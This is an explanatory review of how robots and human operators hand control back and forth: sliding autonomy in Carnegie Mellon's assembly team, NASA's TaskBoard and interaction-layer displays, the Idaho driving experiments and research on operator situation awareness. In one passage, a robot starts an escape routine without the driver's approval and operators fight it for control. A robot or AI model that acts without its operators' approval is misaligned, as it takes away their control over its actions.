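In these simulations, the planner received each change directly and didn't have to detect it in an image. In tests on real images, the best model identified parts correctly 98 per cent of the time in a cluttered indoor scene, but only 83 per cent outdoors and 81 per cent with a different wall design. If the model misses an installed part, the software can't distinguish that part from one a worker has removed, and may send a robot to install it again.

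The software uses construction rules to correct some errors. For instance, it rejects a horizontal part if the studs that should support it are missing. This removes false detections, but it could also reject a real part that a worker had propped up temporarily.

### Robots without a list of steps

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They have no stored list of finished steps to correct, but they can still act as if nothing had changed, because they have learned to perform movements in a certain order.

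In *PRTS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how a robot responded when people interfered with four tasks, with about five trials of each. In one task, people moved a block before the robot could grasp it, took it away while the robot was carrying it, or moved it back after the robot had finished. In another, they waited until the robot had assembled three gears, then returned one to its starting place.

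An older model, π0, largely ignored the changes and continued its usual sequence. Its successor, π0.5, could follow a moved block but often treated the task as complete after somebody had undone it. The new model, PRTS, consistently recovered and repeated only the necessary stages. It had learned to estimate from current camera images how likely an action is to lead to the goal. The researchers intended these trials as qualitative stress tests and gave no success rates, but PRTS handled a kind of interference that the assembly robots' coordination had failed to handle.

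All these changes were visible, but others are not. Soft-boiled and hard-boiled eggs, for example, look identical in the pot (*Heed*, 2026). A robot needs some record of the time to tell them apart, and that record could be wrong if a person took over the cooking for a while. One solution is a memory in ordinary language, which a user can read and correct. This is close to what Kortenkamp and colleagues had wanted for handback. But correcting the text helps only if the robot acts on it, and some models continue the old task when the instruction changes. *Heed* therefore used rewards to train its model to follow the text.

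A supervisor can also leave out a step when giving the next instruction. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes a robot that had to move a kettle, put a mug on the same tray and close the cabinet doors. A supervising AI model took over to move the kettle, and later told the robot to close the doors while the mug was still off the tray. The developers responded by handing over the whole task instead of separate pieces. A human supervisor could make the same mistake. Repeating the original goal when returning control would give the robot a chance to notice the mug.

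The first movement after handback can also cause problems. According to *RAPID* (2026), a humanoid robot that predicts absolute positions may pull back towards familiar postures as soon as the person lets go. Predicting small changes from the current posture makes the transition smoother, at least in situations similar to those in its training. In *Reasoning on Call* (2026), a supervising AI agent intervenes instead of a person. After the intervention, the system discards the movements the robot had already queued and generates new ones from fresh camera images.

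Training may give a robot little practice at resuming work after a person intervenes. *RaC* (2025) ends a training episode once a human intervention is over, because the robot would otherwise start later steps from situations it might not reach by itself. This saves effort when the aim is to improve independent work, but those episodes don't teach the robot to continue from where a person left off.

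### Reporting what happened

Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, tested returning control with a written report from the operator. A large language model directed two robots collecting rubbish and could request help when a robot failed to find or grasp something. The operator took over, solved the problem and described the result in plain language, for example that one robot had placed a towel on the other. The model then updated its plan and continued.

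Twelve people each had 25 minutes per condition to collect six pieces of rubbish:

| Who controlled the robots | Average number collected |
|---|---|
| The person throughout | 2.7 |
| The language model, with help on request | 1.6 |
| The language model alone | 0 |

Working alone, the robot often got stuck in a loop, sometimes searching for an object without detecting that it had dropped it. Help on request was significantly better than no help and not statistically significantly different from full manual control. But all participants tried the conditions in the same order, and no condition provided physical help without a report, so the experiment can't show how much the report contributed.

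When the robot asked for help, some participants typed instructions instead of taking over, and Hasegawa and colleagues thought this contributed to the poorer results with difficult objects. In another case, an operator put a piece of paper in the collection box, but the robots collided while the operator was returning the arm to its starting posture.

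## One operator helping a team of assembly robots

When an operator takes over one robot in a team, the other robots may be waiting for it, measuring its position or moving beside it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked on this problem from 1999, using three robots that joined beams into larger structures. They hoped such teams would eventually build kilometre-wide solar power arrays in orbit, with a few people on Earth helping many teams.

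Full autonomy was not yet feasible, and Sellner and colleagues expected that steering all the robots by hand would take many operators. *Preliminary Results in Sliding Autonomy for Coordinated Teams* adds that the results of steering several robots may depend heavily on the operator's skill. The group therefore wanted robots that worked alone most of the time and called a person when they got stuck.

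### Three robots and a square

| Robot | Hardware | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Crane | A strong platform above the work area that can move and turn in every direction | Holds the corner pieces still |
| Mobile Manipulator | An arm on a wheeled base, with an electromagnet for a hand | Carries the beams and inserts them |
| Roving Eye | A pair of cameras on a wheeled base | Measures where everything is |

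The task was to build a square from four beams and four corner pieces called nodes. The nodes stood on casters to roughly imitate weightlessness, so an unsupported node would roll away if a robot pushed a beam into it. To prevent this, the Crane lowered a hollow frame over the node.

For each side of the square, the Crane braced one node and the Mobile Manipulator inserted one end of a beam. The Crane and the Roving Eye then moved to the beam's other end, where the Crane braced a second node and the Mobile Manipulator made the second insertion. The Mobile Manipulator released the beam and moved to the next side to receive another. The whole square needed eight insertions, each accurate to about half a centimetre and five degrees.

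The robots located objects using only the cameras on the Roving Eye. Cameras on the Mobile Manipulator would have been easier to coordinate, but a beam in its grip could block their view. To simplify vision, the researchers stuck bar codes on every important object. Because each robot had a different job, none could replace another, and only a person could help a robot in trouble.

### Two working layers and no planner

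The robots ran on Syndicate, a three-layer architecture modelled on 3T. Its control layer was based on the program that managed 3T's skills. Each robot had its own set of layers, and Syndicate added direct links between corresponding layers on different robots.

In the control layer, these links let two robots share a fast feedback loop. During an insertion, the Roving Eye measured the positions of the beam and the node and sent them straight to the Mobile Manipulator, which used them to correct its movement. In the sequencing layer, the links kept tasks in order. For example, the Roving Eye couldn't leave for the next corner until the Mobile Manipulator had finished the current insertion, because the Mobile Manipulator would otherwise lose its position data.

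The design included a planning layer, but the researchers had not built it. The sequencing layer contained a fixed order of tasks for the square. Simmons, Singh and colleagues acknowledged in *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly* that a robot could therefore retry a failed task but couldn't work out another route or method. An operator also had no plan to edit and could help only with the tasks in the fixed list.

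### Splitting docking and searching between person and robot

As in 3T, acting and monitoring were separate, and the person or the software could do either. This applied to nearly every task in the sequencing layer, except those that only started other tasks.

Docking a beam and searching for a lost bar code show why both arrangements are useful:

| Task | Who acts | Who monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Docking a beam | The software, which is good at guiding the beam in | The operator, who can see in the video whether the beam is home or stuck |
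| Searching for a bar code | The operator, who can work out where to point the camera | The software, which registers the bar code as soon as it can read it |

During docking, the final gap between beam and node was about the size of the Roving Eye's measurement errors, so a finished joint and a beam jammed just short of completing it could produce the same reading.

The software searched by moving the camera through a grid pattern, without using any knowledge of the worksite. A person who understood the layout could point the camera at the likely places first.

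The operator took over only the hardware that the task needed. During a search, the operator aimed the cameras while the software kept control of the Roving Eye's wheels. When the task ended, the software returned each part of the robot to its previous mode.

### How the rest of the team kept working

Separate monitoring also let the team keep working when the operator took over the Crane, because the Roving Eye could detect a finished brace whether or not a human had steered the Crane. The tasks that depended on the brace then started as usual, so the programmers didn't need a second team schedule for human control.

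Robots whose tasks didn't depend on the one in trouble could also keep working while it waited for the operator. That helps most on a large site with a lot of independent work. On one side of the square, most steps depend on the step before, so a slow operator could still hold up all three robots.

### The 2004 and 2005 trials

The group's first task, which it worked on until 2003, was simpler than assembling the square. The Crane suspended a three-metre beam from a cable above two supports. The Roving Eye tracked the swinging beam and the Mobile Manipulator's hand, and the Mobile Manipulator caught the beam and docked it. The cable let the beam move a little, and the joints allowed errors of about a centimetre.

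*Preliminary Results in Sliding Autonomy for Assembly by Coordinated Teams* (Brookshire, Singh and Simmons, 2004) compares teleoperation, full autonomy and sliding autonomy on the task of docking both ends of a suspended beam. Under sliding autonomy, the robots worked alone while all went well, and the operator could step in at any time, especially when the robots couldn't recover from a failure.

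In *Results in Sliding Autonomy for Multi-robot Spatial Assembly*, Heger, Hiatt and colleagues (2005) then compared two forms of sliding autonomy. They reported that these combined the reliability of teleoperation with the efficiency of autonomy, but that the mental demand on the operator rose in direct proportion to the gain in efficiency. The group reported more favourable results on mental demand from a larger experiment a year later.

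### The 2006 experiment

Sellner and colleagues measured how long the team took to complete one side of the square and how often it succeeded. They used single sides because an earlier pilot study had found no significant difference in completion time between sides.

They compared four modes:

| Mode | What the operator did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Nothing | 24 in total |
| System initiative | Helped only when the robots called | 16 per person |
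| Mixed initiative | Watched constantly, answered calls and could take over at any time | 20 per person |
| Teleoperation | Controlled every robot throughout | 12 per person |

Two project members each completed 48 runs in random order, and the autonomous runs brought the total to 120. The researchers had wanted to recruit outsiders, but after 14 hours of training the novices still took three times as long as the experts.

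The operator sat with her back to the robots. She had video from one of the Roving Eye's cameras and a computer drawing of the parts, and she steered with a knob that she could push, pull and twist in every direction. Under system initiative, the researchers turned off the screen and video and gave her another task until a sound called her back. Under mixed initiative, they told her to take over whenever she thought she could finish something faster than the robots. In both modes, the software determined when to call her by comparing her expected time with the robots'.

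Full autonomy took an average of 7.3 minutes (about 438 seconds) per side. Average times ranged from 437 to 492 seconds across the three modes with any autonomy, compared with 729 to 911 seconds for teleoperation. The fastest run was autonomous and took just over 300 seconds. Many of User 1's teleoperated runs took more than 800 seconds, longer than any of her runs in the other modes.

The robots completed 75 per cent of the sides by themselves, while the teleoperators completed an average of 96 per cent. Success generally rose with human involvement. System initiative did better than autonomy, and mixed initiative did better still. An exception was User 1, whose success rate under system initiative was no higher than the robots' alone. Sellner and colleagues pointed out that help on request adds little if the robots detect few of their failures.

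These percentages come from only 24 runs in each mode and work out to six failures in the autonomous runs and one in the teleoperated runs. If both modes were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The difference in speed is much clearer.

### The cost of a failed run

The average times leave out failed runs, which flatters autonomy because it failed most often. Suppose a team that fails has to clear up and start the side again. The average time to get one finished side is then:

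E = s + F × (1 − p) / p

Here s is the average time of a successful run, p is the chance of success, and F is the time lost to each failure, including cleanup. The average number of failures before a success is (1 − p) / p, which is 1/3 for autonomy and about 1/24 for teleoperation.

If each failure adds ten minutes, autonomy takes 438 + 600/3 = 638 seconds per finished side, compared with 729 + 600/24 = 754 seconds for the faster teleoperator. The faster teleoperator becomes quicker than autonomy once a failure adds more than about 17 minutes, and the slower one does at about 27 minutes. In a laboratory, somebody can walk over and reset the parts. In orbit, a beam that drifts away or bends a node could cause a delay of far more than half an hour, and reliability would matter more than speed on a run without failures.

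Reliability also becomes more important as the structure grows. If each side succeeds independently and any failure ends the job, a 75 per cent success rate gives a 32 per cent chance of completing all four sides. At 96 per cent, the chance is 85 per cent. For a structure with 12 beams, the chances fall to 3 and 61 per cent. A solar array would need thousands of beams, so even the teleoperators' success rate would be too low unless the team could recover from a failed side.

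### What the work demanded of the operators

After each run, the operators completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental effort, time pressure, frustration and similar demands. Teleoperation scored about twice as high as the sliding modes. The researchers left failed runs out of these scores too, and those may have been the most stressful.

The researchers had expected system initiative to be the least demanding mode, since the operator worked on the assembly only when called. User 1 reported a low workload, but User 2 found the mode frustrating, probably because of how the software chose who would do each task. An operator who is faster than the robots is called often, sometimes almost as soon as she has returned to her other work. A slower operator may have to stay available for 15 minutes and hardly be needed, which can be relaxing or tedious.

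Simmons and colleagues later wrote that in the group's experiments, operators who only answered calls had a much lower workload than those who watched constantly. User 2's scores don't fit that claim, and with two participants there is no way to tell which was typical. Sellner and colleagues suggested mixed initiative for highly skilled operators, who would get the same calls for help but have more control over their workload.

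User 1 took slightly longer with mixed initiative than with system initiative, perhaps because she took over tasks that the robots would have done faster. The difference was not statistically significant.

The two modes also differed in several ways at once. Under system initiative, the operator could not interrupt, had no picture until she was called, and had another task to do. Any of these could have affected her success or workload, so the experiment shows the effect of the whole arrangement more than the effect of who may start a transfer.

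The distracting task represented the other teams that an operator might have to look after. Nobody in the experiment helped two teams, and a distracting task can't imitate two teams needing help at the same moment. The results make it plausible that one person could help several teams, but they don't show how many.

### Predicting the value of help

Heger and Singh (2006), in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, used Markov models to study how the team's performance depends on the abilities of the robots and the operator. A Markov model describes a job as a set of states, such as "working" or "stuck", with a probability of moving from each state to each of the others. Given these probabilities, the model predicts how often the job will succeed.

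A small example, much simpler than a real assembly job, shows how this works. The robots start in a "working" state. They finish the side with probability 0.75 and otherwise run into trouble that will ruin it unless somebody helps. They detect a fraction d of these problems and call the operator, who rescues the side with probability h. The chance of finishing is then:

P = 0.75 + 0.25 × d × h

Under mixed initiative, the operator also notices a fraction m of the problems that the robots miss:

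P = 0.75 + 0.25 × h × [ d + (1 − d) × m ]

With h = 0.9 and m = 0.8, which are invented figures, the model predicts:

| Problems the robots detect | Success with help on request | Success if the operator also watches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93% |
| Half | 86% | 95% |
| Nine in ten | 95% | 97% |

If the robots detect almost every fault, an operator who watches them adds only two percentage points and could probably do more good elsewhere. Help on request adds nothing when the robots detect no faults, which resembles User 1's result. Better fault detection in the robots can therefore help as much as a full-time observer.

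Heger and Singh also tested their predictions on the three-robot team and found that the results supported the modelling, with sliding autonomy approaching the efficiency of full autonomy and the reliability of teleoperation. The experiment came from the same laboratory and used the same kind of task, so it provides little evidence of how well such a model would predict a different team's performance.

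### Bigger structures and finer help

By 2007, the group was preparing two harder tasks, one of which was to assemble a grid of nine nodes and 12 beams, with 24 insertions accurate to one or two millimetres. The grid was larger than the area the Crane could reach, so the robots were no longer guaranteed room to work everywhere. Simmons and colleagues could already assemble the new parts and were developing a planning layer to choose the order of work.

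In the other task, Ranger, a four-armed robot at the University of Maryland, was to build a pyramid of six beams in a water tank that simulates weightlessness. Astronauts had assembled the same structure several times in the space shuttle's cargo bay. At that stage, the two groups had connected their software and made Ranger grasp objects, but had not yet assembled anything.

Simmons and colleagues also planned to give operators more ways to help. In the existing system, an operator who wanted the robots to use a different node had to take over the robot and do the work by hand. Under the plan, the operator could say "use Node B instead of Node A", or ask for the left side before the right, and the robots would then continue on their own. Such a correction takes seconds, while manual docking takes minutes, so one person could help more teams. The operator would also be helping at the sequencing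 and planning layers instead of the control layer.

Two recent systems have abilities that the Carnegie Mellon team lacked, but neither shows how well a remote operator could rescue a team of real robots during construction. Surface Avatar let an astronaut assign whole tasks or control the robots directly, but the robots weren't building anything. Chen and Deng's software for timber frames provides the missing planner, but they designed it for an on-site worker and tested the planning with simulated robots.

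## Displays and controls for taking over

An operator who wants assembly robots to use a different node must first see which node they are heading for. Each layer of the software therefore needs a display of its current work and a control for changing it. Kortenkamp and colleagues built such displays and controls for the TaskBoard's robot arm. They assumed that operators would be well trained but have little screen space. They wanted to help operators catch errors quickly, compare the arm's intended state with its actual one, and move the arm easily by hand.

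### Five tools for three layers

| Part of the interface | Layer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Skill network viewer | Control | See which skills are running |
| Teleoperation panels | Control | Move the arm by hand |
| Movable 3-D model | Control | See the robot and its surroundings; choose a new position for the arm |
| Checklist | Sequencing | See which steps are finished, running or still to come |
| Plan editor | Planning | Change who does each task and when, before work starts |

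The checklist was only a display. To take over a step, the operator used the separate level-of-autonomy menu.

The skill network viewer was meant for experienced users. One skill passed on arm positions from the operator's screen, and another passed on positions from the sequencer. If the arm did not respond to an operator who had just taken over, the viewer could show whether the right skill was running. Another window listed which of the system's programs were working, which helped users tell a failed step from a crashed vision program.

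Unlike a predictive display, the 3-D model sent the robot only the position the operator finally chose, not every movement on the way there.

### Reading one checklist item

When the sequencer started a task, the interface opened a list for it and added an item for each step. Kortenkamp and colleagues gave the example of a robot refitting a heat-shielding blanket after a repair, though a person did this on the TaskBoard itself. The robot had grasped the blanket, so that item had a tick. The next item, moving the blanket into place, was in progress, so it was blue with a box around it. The last item, letting go, was grey.

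With invented values, the middle item might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Move arm until blanket is in place |
| Responsible agent | Robot |
| Status | Executing |
| Predicted state | Blanket in place |
| Actual state | Blanket not in place |
| Start time | 10:42:00 |
| Duration | 35 seconds so far |

The two states are bound to differ while the arm is moving. If they still differ long after the step should have ended, the operator can use the list to find the fault:

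- If the item for the grasp predicts a full gripper but the actual state is "empty", the robot never picked up the blanket. The operator should have it repeat that step.
- If the grasp succeeded but the arm has stopped short, the problem is probably in the control layer. The operator can check the skills or move the arm by hand.
- If every step succeeded but the cover under the blanket is still open, the plan was wrong, and repeating a step won't help.

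A match is only as reliable as the robot's sensors. A mismatch can also be false, as when wrong data labels made the shuttle arm's moving joints appear to have stalled. Each item on the list also stops updating when its task ends, so if the blanket slips off ten minutes later, its item will still have a tick and two matching states. An operator returning from a break therefore needs a current view of the worksite as well as the list.

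### The interaction layer

Schreckenghost described a fourth layer of software for 3T, the interaction layer, which collected information from the other three and linked each control action to its intended effect. It supported three kinds of work:

- **Live monitoring.** Operators could follow the steps, alarms and equipment readings, and see which of a RAP's alternative methods the sequencer had chosen.
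- **Review of past activity.** Logs and graphs helped operators trace the commands and conditions that led to a fault while nobody was watching.
- **Intervention.** Operators could change the sequencer's memory or carry out one of its steps by hand.

Correcting a robot's memory and doing a step by hand solve different problems. Suppose a robot is holding a fire extinguisher, but its memory lists the gripper as empty. An operator can correct the memory and let the robot put the extinguisher away. If the memory is right but the robot can't open its gripper, somebody has to do the step by hand. Editing the memory is quicker, but an operator who records a loose bolt as tight may make the robot start the next step too soon.

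During the Phase III life-support test, the developers found that to support these displays, they had to modify the control software to export its actions and their intended effects. An open valve and a falling oxygen level in a tank could mean that the tank is leaking or that the sequencer is supplying the incinerator as planned, so the operator needs to know what the sequencer is trying to do. The software also had to answer requests for information, make its own requests to people, and let them start control tasks manually.

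A recent experiment supports making a robot's intentions visible. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people steered a robot arm with a joystick while software guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. In some trials the current guess was shown on a screen or spoken aloud, while in others they had to infer it from the arm's movement.

Every form of feedback increased the share of time that the software's guess was correct and reduced how often it changed. The researchers treated each change as a sign that the user had corrected the robot, which is an indirect measure. Giving people the software's confidence in several possible objects had no clear advantage over giving them only its best guess. For shelving groceries, 52 per cent of participants preferred the detailed visual display. For sorting recycling on a cluttered table, only 16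 per cent did, and 48 per cent preferred a single box around the robot's target. Operators may therefore need the robot's current goal on the main screen, with details available on request.

### Several people in different places

A crew in a space habitat can't spend all day at a life-support console. Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues described a prototype, the Distributed Collaboration and Interaction system, in *An Environment for Distributed Collaboration Among Humans and Software Agents*. It addressed several problems, including autonomy that people couldn't adjust enough, software that didn't work the way they imagined, and important events that nobody told them about.

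*Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, by Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues, describes a design in which each crew member has a personal software assistant, called an Ariel agent, that acts as a go-between with the control software and the rest of the crew.

Suppose a pump fails while the engineer responsible for it is working in the plant chamber. The assistant uses the engineer's role to decide whether to report the failure, and personal preferences can't block a notice that the role requires. The assistant then chooses how to send the notice based on whether the engineer is online, what device they are using, and whether they prefer sound, graphics or email.

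If the engineer decides to control the pump remotely, the system checks whether they have permission, which depends on how much of the equipment the command would affect. It also resolves conflicts with anyone else giving commands and adjusts the automatic control so it won't interfere.

The assistant then tracks the manual work so that the planner can update the schedule. Commands sent through a computer are direct evidence of this work. For other work, the assistant relies on the person's location and planned tasks, which are weaker evidence because someone who stands beside a filter at the scheduled time may not have replaced it. A separate program looks for human actions that could have harmful effects.

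Schreckenghost and colleagues designed the system for groups in which everyone has a separate role and a central plan keeps their work from clashing. They left joint tasks, such as a person and a robot repairing something together, for later. The system could therefore help several people supervise several machines, but it did not yet help them trade control within one task.

### The Idaho experiments

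The accounts of the TaskBoard interface and the interaction layer describe what operators could do but include no tests of how well they did it. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory ran such tests on a different kind of interface, for driving a wheeled robot in another room. Bruemmer, Few and colleagues (2005), in *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control*, reported three experiments with a robot that had four modes:

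- In **tele mode**, the person controls every movement.
- In **safe mode**, the person drives, but the robot slows down and stops before a collision.
- In **shared mode**, the robot drives and the person can redirect it with a joystick.
- In **autonomous mode**, the person only assigns tasks, such as searching an area.

All the participants used either safe or shared mode:

| Participants | Task | Comparison | Average results |
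|---|---|---|---|
| 107 visitors to a science exhibition | Find up to five objects in 60 seconds | Safe or shared mode | 2.35 objects in safe mode, 2.87 in shared mode |
| 64 visitors to a science centre | Map as much of a maze as possible in 3 minutes | Video or a 3-D map, both in safe mode | 14.3 errors with video, 11.0 with the map |
| 120 people in teams of six | Find three mannequins in the maze | Safe or shared mode | 641 seconds and 25.1 errors in safe mode, 467 seconds and 16.8 errors in shared mode |

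The joystick vibrated when a driver kept pushing towards an obstacle after the robot had blocked that movement, and the researchers counted each vibration as an error. They measured workload by counting joystick movements, which is imprecise because a driver can think hard while barely moving their hand.

A problem with video prompted the second experiment. As a robot approaches a doorway, the frame leaves the camera's view before the robot reaches it. The driver sees the next room, assumes the robot is through, and can't understand why it won't move. The 3-D map showed the robot among the walls it had detected with its laser. The driver could look out from the robot's position or down on the whole maze, which gave a better chance of seeing what was blocking the way.

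People who used the 3-D map made 23 per cent fewer errors than those with video and moved the joystick 14 per cent less. They explored about as much of the maze and rated their feeling of control only slightly higher, at 7.2 out of 10 compared with 7.1. Both groups also had a flat map, so the experiment did not test video alone. The whole interface with the 3-D map needed only 64,000 bits per second, while the video feed needed 3 million. This makes the map useful in a bunker or cave where a video link would fail. But the map couldn't replace video for recognising a person or an unusual object, and Bruemmer and colleagues expected the best interface to combine the two.

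In the third experiment, different members of each team handled the driving, the camera and the navigation, to lighten each person's workload. Shared mode was still 27 per cent faster than safe mode. Drivers also made a third fewer errors in shared mode, but mostly because the runs were shorter. They made about 2.3 errors per minute in safe mode and 2.2 in shared mode. All the drivers had the 3-D map, so these results don't show whether it helped.

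Sharing control also affected how people worked with each other. Some drivers refused to turn when their teammates told them to, saying it was better to let the robot choose the path.

The robot normally allowed people to change modes as they worked, but each participant in these experiments used only one. The results therefore compare the modes and don't measure how well people switch between them. An earlier trial gave some evidence on switching. When the robot got stuck in shared mode, it started an escape routine without the driver's approval, and some drivers fought it for control. The researchers then changed the software to require approval first.

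The Idaho results come from beginners, many of them teenagers, whose runs averaged less than 11 minutes in every experiment. NASA designed its displays for trained people supervising long sequences of steps. The Idaho experiments are good evidence that a map can reduce driving errors, but they don't show whether a checklist helps an operator find a failed step.

### Recent trials of editing and switching

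The trial in *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a checklist and a plan editor. A language model turned written requests into steps for a two-armed robot, such as picking up a cup and placing it in a box. Thirty-five people used three versions of the interface in varying order. One hid the steps, so people could only reword their requests. Another showed the main steps. The full version also let people open each step, watch it in simulation, and change its order or details.

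People felt more in control with the full version than with the version that hid the steps, and found the robot easier to understand, but they were no more successful at the task. The full version was also more demanding than the version that only showed the steps, with average workload scores of 38 and 30 out of 100. This difference was significant only for the easiest task, clearing a table, where several people saw no need for the editing tools.

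Schroder and colleagues concluded that people need to both see and edit the steps. The results don't fully support this, because the version that only showed the steps did not differ significantly from either of the others in perceived control or understanding. People edited their plans before the real robot moved, so the trial did not test taking over during a task.

*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of correcting a robot while it drives. In a simulated forest, people either switched to manual steering or shifted the robot's planned path to one side while it kept driving itself. Their controls had a one-second delay, and they had to avoid toxic pools that the robot couldn't detect. Two experiments with 20 people each found no significant difference in workload, completion time or exposure to the pools, even though people in the second also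 had to look for animals. The workload results were about five times as likely if the two methods were equally demanding as if they differed. Preferences were also almost evenly split, so a designer could reasonably offer both.

Both methods rely on the operator to notice when the robot needs correcting. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, tested a display meant to help with this. A robot followed a set route through a mock disaster site, and the operator could take over at any time to look for victims. The operator also had a second task, comparing pairs of rotated shapes, that competed for attention. In one of two five-minute runs, the screen also showed three scores between 0 and 1, for signs of human activity, radiation, and interference with the robot's laser. A sound warned the operator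 when a score rose.

The scores led the 14 participants whose results the researchers analysed to switch faster between autonomous and manual control, report a lower workload and feel more confident in their own understanding of the situation. The participants did not find significantly more victims or complete the route significantly more often with the scores.

Ruan and colleagues called the study exploratory and did not correct for testing 12 measures. A common correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, and their lowest was 0.007, so some of the apparent benefits may be due to chance. The warning sound may also have caused some of the faster switching, although a few people waited for the three-second sound to finish before taking over.

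## Operator awareness when retaking control

A warning sound can bring an operator back to the screen within seconds, but the operator then has to work out what the robot was doing and what went wrong. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. It includes perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. People often react more slowly or perform worse when they take over from automation they were not actively working with, a difficulty known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

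### Three levels of awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley treated perception, comprehension and projection as three levels of awareness. Suppose a robot arm is replacing a battery, and its gripper misses the handle:

- **Perception:** the operator sees that the gripper has closed and the arm is rising.
- **Comprehension:** the operator realises that the jaws are too close together to be holding the handle, so the old battery is still in the bay.
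- **Projection:** the operator predicts that the arm will soon push the new battery into the old one.

Automation can weaken awareness at any level. An operator who is busy elsewhere doesn't see the gripper close. One who looks up in time may see the gap between the jaws but not know how wide it should be, because the robot normally checks it. Even an operator who understands that the grasp failed may not expect the next movement, because the software chose the order of the steps.

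The operator also has to keep track of the automation's settings. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, gave the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, that angle requires a descent rate of only about 800 feet per minute. If they did make this error, the autopilot followed its settings correctly, but the aircraft descended about four times as fast as the crew intended.

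### Four causes of poor takeovers

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) lists several possible causes of operators' difficulty in taking over from automation: inattention, a shift from active to passive information processing, changes in feedback, and loss of skill. These causes need different remedies.

**Inattention** is the most obvious reason operators may lack awareness when they retake control. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

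Results are less consistent in studies of partially automated cars. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, noted that some studies had found a marked increase in glances away from the road, but that findings on both glances and workload were mixed. Glances are also only indirect evidence about takeovers, since a driver can look at the road without being ready to steer.

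Passive monitoring can reduce awareness even when the operator pays attention. A passenger may watch a route every day and still be unable to drive it from memory. According to Bainbridge, people who control a plant by hand remember the predictions and decisions they have made about it, which are more useful than raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build, so some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

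**Poor feedback** leaves even an active, attentive operator without the information they need. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank has a slowly growing leak, the controller may keep opening the supply valve further, so the level looks normal until the valve is fully open. The operator then takes over a fault that may be hours old. A display of the valve's position would have given an earlier warning. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) uses aviation examples to argue that human-factors specialists should focus on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when the automation works as designed but an accident still follows.

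Loss of skill affects what the operator can do after understanding the problem. Bainbridge described experienced operators who could move a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, while beginners made it oscillate around the target. Without practice, an experienced operator can go back to controlling the process like a beginner. This can also make a fault harder to diagnose, because the operator may not know whether a strange response comes from the machine or from their own misjudged correction.

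An alarm therefore helps with inattention but can't restore an operator's skill or tell them why the robot chose its last five steps.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argued that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. These tasks are often the hardest, and automating the easy ones removes the practice that would have prepared the operator for the hard ones. An operator also usually takes over when something is wrong, and so needs more skill and less other work than usual.

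Better automation can leave operators with even less practice. Suppose a robot performs one step per minute. If one step in 20 fails, the operator gets three chances to practise every hour. If one in 1,000 fails, the operator waits almost 17 hours between failures, and the next one may be of a type they have never seen. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

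The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, so they could rely on skills that later operators would never acquire. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that was impractical, time on a simulator. For a similar reason, the TaskBoard's designers let people take over from a robot that didn't need help.

Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Written procedures omit these faults too, so employers train operators to follow instructions but still rely on the operators' intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation.

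If a computer can consider more factors than a person, and do it faster, someone monitoring its decisions can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. They can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge pointed out that it is odd to give this job to someone whose judgement the designer thought inadequate for making the decision.

Some failures also happen too quickly for a person to take over. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was reasonable if the process could safely run for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. The plant should not be built if that response cannot be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

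### Laboratory evidence

Endsley and Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that reasons from stored knowledge, did some or all of the decision-making. They varied how much control people kept, then made the expert system fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. People who kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought passive processing was the most likely cause of the loss.

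Later researchers found a similar pattern across other tasks. More automation improves performance when the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compared this to trees, which fall harder the higher they are.

Their main evidence was a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage, or if it also took over later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. The meta-analysis calculated a rank correlation for each experiment. A score of +1 means that a measure rose consistently with automation, −1 that it fell consistently, and 0 that there was no overall trend.

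| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |

Endsley and Kiris's experiment showed the problem more clearly than most, with correlations of −0.84 for both situation awareness and performance after failure. These correlations measure how consistent the trends were but not how large, so a takeover that is consistently one second slower could produce the same correlation as one that is consistently a minute slower.

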